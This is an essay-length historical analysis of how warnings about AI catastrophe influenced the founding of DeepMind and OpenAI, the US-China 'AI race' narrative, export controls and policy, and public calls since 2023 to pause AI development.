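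Yudkowsky wrote a great deal online about the danger, and the institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. One of its funders was the investor Peter Thiel. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and Shane Legg, a computer scientist, came to the conference looking for money to start DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Few investors took AGI seriously at the time, so Hassabis and Legg might have had trouble finding another. Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes a lecture in which he described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

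Popular writing played only an indirect part, since Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through a conference and a personal introduction. They also didn't need Yudkowsky to interest them in AGI. Legg had worked for an AI start-up and completed a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" in 2008, the year before he met Hassabis, according to the article *Shane Legg* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 2009 he criticised the institute for betting everything on a single, tightly controlled design, and said it would do better to fund several promising teams and drop the ones that failed.

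Other popular books may have mattered more to them. Legg has said he came to expect AGI within a few decades after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Metacast's *Sebastian Mallaby*, which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer, mentions the influence of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. tianpan.co (2026) retells a story from the biography in which Hassabis read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who must save the human race, and felt that someone had finally written a book about him. He was already partway through a neuroscience doctorate, so the novel probably flattered an existing ambition rather than creating one. Kurzweil's book more likely changed what its reader did, but it was a mostly cheerful forecast rather than a warning.

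### Bostrom's readers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals disastrous for them, and that people might get only one chance to design it safely. Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers on 3 August 2014, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). But Musk was already worried before the book came out. In June he had told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on what they were doing, and had mentioned the *Terminator* films.

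Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, left a fuller record of what he had read. In two blog posts in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also referred to thought experiments about keeping an AI in a box, which Yudkowsky had made well known. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and Luke Muehlhauser (then MIRI's executive director).

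Altman apparently had the nuclear precedent in mind too. His list of failed predictions includes Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which had annoyed Szilard, and ends with the opinion of "many otherwise smart people" in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was ridiculous.

However, Altman was interested in AI long before Bostrom's book appeared. He had been a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, and remembered his adviser's excitement that a single algorithm might explain all intelligence. In *AI*, a 2014 post, Altman wrote that AGI might not work but would be "the biggest development in technology ever" if it did. He cited the ideas of Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google, and did not mention Bostrom or the possibility of extinction. Altman already accepted that AGI could be very powerful, so Bostrom's book probably did more to persuade him of its danger than of its potential.

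In his 2015 posts, Altman asked for government regulation. He wanted officials to monitor companies' progress, require safeguards and fund safety research. But he also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought the first superhuman machine was likely to matter so much. Someone who believes that has a reason to want the right people to build it first. Karnofsky later described this reaction in his essay on how warnings can backfire.

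### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and, with many others, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two others should decide how to use the technology. He and Musk had also been planning a public letter on regulation. Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was under way, when he could release the letter with a message about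 the constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then.

In November 2015, Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending. He wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, less than 4 per cent of the advertised $1 billion.

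OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, as their rival. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make its recruits large counter-offers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years had probably passed 10 per cent, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Arthur Compton had reasoned similarly about German physicists in 1942, but DeepMind really was trying to build AGI, and MIRI had helped it find its first major investor.

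Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Brockman shared the fear. In September 2017 they told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed that Hassabis might create one, but they had come to worry that Musk might too.

The emails also show how the founders responded to a piece of popular writing. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised their promise to share their work, in an essay that the Future of Life Institute reposted as *Should AI Be Open*. He argued that if AI could improve itself very rapidly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help whoever had the most computers and the fewest scruples. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent the essay to Musk, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as they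 got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

They took the essay as a reason for eventual secrecy and did not discuss slowing down. It may not have changed even their plans about secrecy. In June Altman already expected to discuss which work to keep private, and in a November email that OpenAI has published, he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

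Musk gave a different explanation of OpenAI's origins at the trial in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him as testifying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page, a co-founder of Google, had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and accused Musk of favouring humans over the digital beings of the future. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, so it suited him to describe that purpose as protecting humanity from Google. The argument with Page cannot have started Musk's fear of AI, which he had tweeted about the year before. But it may explain why he funded a competitor instead of only promoting Bostrom's book.

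### Altman's tribute

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

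The newsletter Smoking Robot interprets this as Altman hitting back at a critic. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) also suggests he may have been trolling Yudkowsky, who had recently said he cried alone at night after OpenAI was founded. Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) mentions the prize but not the joke, and describes Yudkowsky as someone Altman "thinks deserves" it, which is a stronger claim than Altman made.

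Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky and also telling the truth. In December 2022 Yudkowsky said he could not remember ever meeting Altman, so any influence must have come through his writing or through other people. Altman's 2015 posts refer to AI in a box and thank MIRI's director, which suggests that he had read Yudkowsky or talked to people who had. But the released 2015 emails in which the founders decided to start OpenAI name neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. Almost the only evidence that Yudkowsky was critical to that decision is Altman's own tweet, written more than seven years later.

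### How many years?

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the largest effects of worrying about AI catastrophe was to create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the whole field. Alexander Berger, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, repeated the idea in an interview without endorsing it. Yudkowsky has written that the harm from OpenAI's launch outweighs everything else its founders have achieved. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, acknowledge the institute's part in this history and speak of "ambivalence or regret".

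People who think the warnings sped AI up by years can describe a plausible series of steps. Thiel's money let DeepMind start before AGI was fashionable. Its results impressed Google and frightened Musk, whose money and fame helped OpenAI recruit. OpenAI then trained ever larger language models and released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which Google and many others hurried to catch up. Suppose, to invent some figures, that OpenAI brought today's systems forward by two years, and that there was a 30 per cent chance that nobody would have started anything like it without the warnings. The expected acceleration would be

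0.3 × 24 = 7.2 months,

which is far more than Laurence's newspaper story or Wells's novel can plausibly have caused.

Both of those figures could easily be too high. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it on two video-game graphics cards, a kind of hardware that had become cheap and powerful because so many people played video games. This result did more than any book to convince companies that neural networks worked, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no influence on it.

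Google was already investing in neural networks by then. It set up a research group for them in 2011, bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its language models. Google wanted better search, translation and advertising, and would have kept paying for this research even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

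In a post's footnote about when superhuman AI might arrive, Altman wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had done better than he expected, for example at captioning photographs and playing video games. He did not rely on Bostrom there, and he would have seen those results whether or not he had read *Superintelligence*.

OpenAI also hired many people who would have worked on AI anyway. In February 2016 Brockman listed what competitors were paying. Google was giving Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI wanted to hire, $165,000 a year and $600,000 in stock, and Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI therefore moved researchers between laboratories more than it added new ones to the field. It may still have sped up their work. Sutskever thought at the time that the main obstacle was a shortage of ideas, which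 came from "top people", more than a lack of large computer clusters. If he was right, bringing several of those people together with a sense of urgency could have saved time. The bidding for researchers must also have attracted students to the field.

The strongest case that the warnings sped up AI concerns the release of chatbots. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but held it back from the general public, and might have kept doing so for some time if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, the race to sell such systems could plausibly have started a year or two later. The underlying research would have been delayed less, because Google was doing much of it. Only part of this difference in timing can be attributed to the warnings, since Altman wanted to work on AGI before he wrote about its dangers and Musk was already afraid of Google.

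Even a small part of two years would be the largest acceleration in any case so far. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, doubts that warnings in general drive AI forward but makes an exception for OpenAI, and asks whether there is "anything else on that scale".

### The researchers who came to make it safe

Another commenter in the same discussion argues that market forces would have produced AGI eventually, so people could choose only whether the dangerous technology arrived with or without a warning. Others add that the leading laboratories could have developed inside a hedge fund or an ordinary technology company, with founders who had never thought about the risk.

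The writing that interested Musk and Altman in AGI also led people to fund much of the early research on making it safe. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for grants in AI safety, about a quarter of what he later put into OpenAI. DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which worried about AI largely because of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety. Both laboratories employed safety researchers long before they had a product that could hurt many people.

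This reply is most convincing if the warnings did not speed AI up very much, because Google would have reached the same point at about the same time. In that case, the world gained a field of safety research with little harm. But if the warnings brought AGI several years closer, safety researchers lost years of working time that they may have needed more than jobs at the laboratories.

MIRI helped to create the field, but it now says that its efforts failed and that companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to control it. The institute concentrated on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to raising the alarm, with the 2025 book as its main effort that year (MIRI, 2025). It now wants governments to stop the work of a company it once helped to find its first investor, and it has returned to popular writing to persuade them.

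### Fear as advertising

When Seymour and Serazio argued in 2026 that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, they were repeating an older complaint. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and makes them sound frightening. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise that AI will bring paradise and people who predict that it will bring apocalypse share an inflated idea of what it can do. The claim that this idea is inflated has become weaker as AI has improved, but a company could still gain from a true warning.

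The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks the critics have misread AI researchers. He writes that the researchers "truly do believe" there is a reasonable chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and that anyone who looks for a different motive will be confused by what they do.

The founders also expressed their fear in private emails, where they had nobody to sell to, which suggests that it wasn't only a sales pitch. Musk told Brockman about his stress over DeepMind in a message about salaries, which neither man expected strangers to read. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concludes that Musk seemed sincere at the time, although its writer dislikes him.

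Altman's emails are harder to judge because he was writing to Musk, a very rich man who had already said in public that AI frightened him. In a review quoted on W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, the law professor Tim Wu says that Altman turned "Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money". But Altman had published his own fears before he had an AI laboratory to raise money for, and had asked governments to regulate an industry he was investing in.

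The founders also missed an obvious opportunity to advertise OpenAI with fear. In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening of its announcement. Musk said that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people, and that everyone would read the opening and the press would quote it. In their drafts, both men promised to benefit humanity and keep the power of AI from becoming too concentrated, but neither mentioned danger. This suggests they did not think that predicting the end of the world was the best way to attract recruits.

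In their 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions. They compared this mistake to the attitude of experts who dismissed AI safety because they did not really believe they would build AGI. The letter is good evidence that Sutskever and Brockman felt both fear and greed, since they admitted to the greed while explaining the fear.

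The trial did not settle the question of motive. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as one over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

A sincere warning can also bring in money, so evidence about motives cannot show whether warnings work as advertising. That would take evidence from investors and customers, such as a memo in which a fund gives the danger of AI as a reason to buy shares, or a comparison of what similar companies raised with and without such warnings. Musk is the best documented example of someone who gave money out of fear. Microsoft, OpenAI's first large corporate partner, seems to have had more ordinary reasons. In September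 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, a discount larger than everything Musk gave. The purpose stated in the draft terms was to speed up the development of deep learning on Microsoft's own cloud service and software.

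## The story of an AI race with China

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Over the next eight years, American companies, commissions and essayists turned this into a much stronger claim, that China was racing to build AGI and that whoever built it first would dominate the world. People have used this claim to argue for bigger military budgets, fewer AI laws and a ban on selling advanced chips to China. More recently, some have used it to argue for allowing those sales.

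### The 2017 plan and its American readers

China's leaders may themselves have been responding to a rival. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* suggests that Beijing was scared of losing to the Americans, but acknowledges that the timing of the plan could be a coincidence.

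Some Americans called the plan a new "Sputnik moment". In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in Transformer.

Also in 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Two years earlier, Altman had proposed his own "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, with Google as the rival. The pitch to the officials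 does not seem to have worked, and OpenAI later got billions from Microsoft and other investors.

Other companies used China to argue against regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling "behind Chinese competitors".

The claim gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission reported that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of the equipment used to make chips.

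### Budgets and chips

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell software to the armed forces, had pressed for an increase by warning about China, and both won large contracts. But the Pentagon was already interested in AI. It had started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, three months before China published its plan. The increase was also much smaller than the fivefold one the commission wanted, which would have brought the request to about $4 billion. The 2024 figure was about 0.2 per cent of the Pentagon's total request that year. Warnings about China probably made the AI requests easier to defend, but the totals do not show that the warnings caused the increase.

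The evidence is better for export controls. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Liu cites a *WIRED* report that traces the restrictions to a small group of officials who had overlapped at CSET, a research centre in Washington, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the National Security Commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

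Matheny and his colleagues did not need the commission's report to persuade them, because some of them had helped develop its ideas. The government would probably have imposed some controls anyway. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China, and officials had ordinary military reasons to keep the best chips out of Chinese weapons. Fear of losing a race to AGI more plausibly affected how broad the controls were. The controls were also an attempt to slow AI development, but only in China.

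After ChatGPT's release, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Liu names CSET and the RAND Corporation among the organisations that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Both received money from Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, which may therefore have helped to spread the "competition" frame that Karnofsky warned about in 2023.

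Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. This gives Liu a reason to go easy on the funder, but the article includes it among those who spread the story. A more obvious source of bias is that Liu based the article largely on a paper written with three others, including Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who is the best-known critic of the race story.

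AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that people who warn of extinction have fed the idea of an arms race, and that this has contributed to increasingly aggressive export controls. Matheny's career gives this some support. However, someone can believe that AI might kill everyone without believing that America should build it first, and many of the people who gave the warnings wanted nobody to build it.

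### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long online essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that China was not "at all out of the game yet". He quoted Winston Churchill's 1924 speculation about a bomb "no bigger than an orange" that could destroy a block of buildings. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity to stay ahead.

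Aschenbrenner also took the danger seriously and used it as a reason to race. He argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it by pausing to make the technology safe, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. For example, a country that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country that is only six months ahead would use up its whole lead.

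*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that American leaders would then use their lead to work on safety. It also points out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. Lawfare adds that racing ahead often speeds up competitors too, because they copy and reverse-engineer the leader's work.

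In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. People in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. He may well have influenced the commissioners, but they could have got the idea from someone else, and the order of events does not show who persuaded them.

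The evidence is clearer for investors. Shortly after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This is some of the best evidence that writing about dangerous AI can attract money. But his investors were presumably betting on his forecast of demand for chips and power, which could be right even if China was not racing. Much of the money would also have bought existing shares from other investors, which does little to fund new data centres.

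### An advertisement to the President

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

Trump made his first important decision on AI before the advertisement appeared. On his first day in office, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, which his party had promised to do the previous summer. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could work through problems step by step nearly as well as the best American one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". R1 could not have caused a decision promised months before, so in this case the race with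 China was a justification given afterwards.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first line says the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and connected every proposal to beating China, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. The companies also had personal connections to the government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior advisers on AI, had been a managing director at Scale AI. These connections make it likely that the industry influenced the plan, but companies could have done so in private meetings, without advertisements.

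The two administrations drew opposite conclusions from the same claim. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China to stop it from reaching AGI first. David Sacks argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology. He thought it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed. The government later allowed it to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. If people can use the race with China to defend both restricting and allowing chip sales, their other beliefs and interests must be deciding which one they support.

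### China as an argument against AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. He may have had other reasons, since much of the AI industry is in his state and had lobbied him hard. The China argument was part of that pressure, and there is no good way to tell how much it added.

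The story had even less success the following year, when Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Advertisements for the moratorium warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Many members of Congress had nevertheless adopted the language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and competition with China, and that several senators then did the same. Chris Coons, a Democrat, suggested that AI with American values could help hold back the "Chinese system". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, who talked at a hearing in May 2025 about beating China. Senators had many other reasons to worry about China, so the witnesses may have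 given them an argument for a view they already held.

### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that China and the United States compete in AI, but he objects to the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He says this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using China to justify it.

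Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence comes from what the Chinese government has published and paid for. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get factories, hospitals and other users to adopt AI, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. The government had not pooled the country's computing power for one large project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they see less point in building ever larger language models.

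Chinese companies also spend much less. Zhipu AI, one of the leading developers, had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. That money was for the AI industry in general, so it does not show that China had a Manhattan Project, but it does show that China was interested in AI.

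The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their companies are serious competitors. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors reacted to the success of DeepSeek's R1. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves report that Chinese companies set the global standard for openly available models, which led OpenAI and others to change what they released. The Lowy Institute thinks that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely. The competition is therefore real, but it is doubtful that the first country to achieve superintelligence could prevent others from doing so.

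China might also be holding back because it lacks the chips to race. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted by IT Brief New Zealand). A government short of chips has good reason to concentrate on applications, whatever it would do with more. If so, the export controls may have helped produce the restraint that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes, and lifting them could end it.

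A secret Chinese project would not appear in a published strategy. But it would need enormous data centres, which would be harder to hide than the atomic laboratories of 1942. Americans believed in a missile gap for years because of estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Satellite images then showed that it had built far fewer.

### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" partly because he thinks it could be self-fulfilling. If American officials race because they believe China is racing, Chinese officials may conclude they have to race too. A simple game with invented numbers shows when this would happen. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values are the same with the roles swapped.

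| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China racing. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* to the United States, and holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*. Racing is the better choice if *p* is more than one third. Suppose that American officials start at 20 per cent and hold back, and then a year of alarming essays and advertisements moves them to 40 per cent. They start racing. Chinese officials see this and start racing too, so the essays, which were wrong when they came out, become correct. Each country now gets 2 instead of 4.

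This works only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If the first country to build superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else, racing alone might be worth 5 instead of 3. Racing would then be the better choice no matter how unlikely it was that China was racing. An official who believed Aschenbrenner about decisive advantage would therefore want to race even if they accepted everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China. An official who also thought the winner would lose control of the superintelligence would have much less reason to race, because winning would be worth little.

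Some evidence suggests that American actions have changed what China does. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Huawei has developed its own AI chips and the systems to run them. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions and Chinese retaliation each make the other worse. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

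These are reactions to export controls and official plans, and none shows that Chinese leaders decided to race to superintelligence. The Shanghai account also comes from only one participant, though that person had no obvious reason to invent the difficulty.

### Rivals who also want rules

Some of the people who did most to spread the rivalry claim have also argued for restraint. In March 2025, two months after his advertisement, Wang joined Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. They thought an American bid for exclusive control could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long called for tighter chip controls, and in 2024 he proposed that a group of democracies stay ahead of China and then offer other countries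 a share of the benefits. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". This is unusually direct evidence that a president used the claim of a rivalry to justify refusing a request to slow down. But he also said that people were warning about "things that won't happen", so he might have refused even without a Chinese competitor.

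Less than two weeks later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the first meeting by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate channel for dealing with incidents. According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Trump administration has since begun to set up its first system for policing AI companies, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

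Chinese officials now discuss advanced AI more openly than they did when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote their article. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, though this cautious wording does not commit it to any particular approach. This makes it harder to cite official silence as evidence that China is not interested in superintelligence. Even if China is interested, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still found no clear public sign that it was trying to build superintelligence first.

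## Public calls to slow AI since 2023

While some writers told Americans to outrun China, others publicly asked the AI companies to slow down. By the end of 2026 two leading companies had delayed training runs, which raises the question of whether those requests influenced the delays.

### A six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. It suggested that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI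 researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", so it had no GPT-5 training to stop. He gave no sign that the letter had changed the company's plans. The same month, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best available. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and released it in December. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and some critics suspected that he wanted OpenAI to wait while he caught up.

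The letter probably didn't speed anything up either. ChatGPT had been out for four months, and the companies already knew that large language models were powerful.

The letter had more effect on politicians. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. None of these measures required anyone to train a model more slowly. The letter was only partly responsible for them, since politicians had also used ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers.

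### A bestseller, and what the public already thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose institute had helped DeepMind find its first investor, asked for far more than a six-month pause. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argued that anyone who built superintelligence with methods like today's would lose control of it, and that it would kill everyone. They wanted an international treaty to stop the work, which governments would enforce, as a last resort, with military strikes on data centres.

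The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, with endorsements from the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found the argument clear but the conclusion hard to accept, while *New Scientist* titled its review "No, AI isn't going to kill us all". Goertzel (2026), writing as a veteran of AGI research, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released stronger models before the end of the year the book came out.

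*AI 2027*, published online in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, describes a scenario in which AI systems automate their own development and may then wipe out humanity. Vice President JD Vance discussed it in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he read it. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and what would happen to Americans if it did not. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

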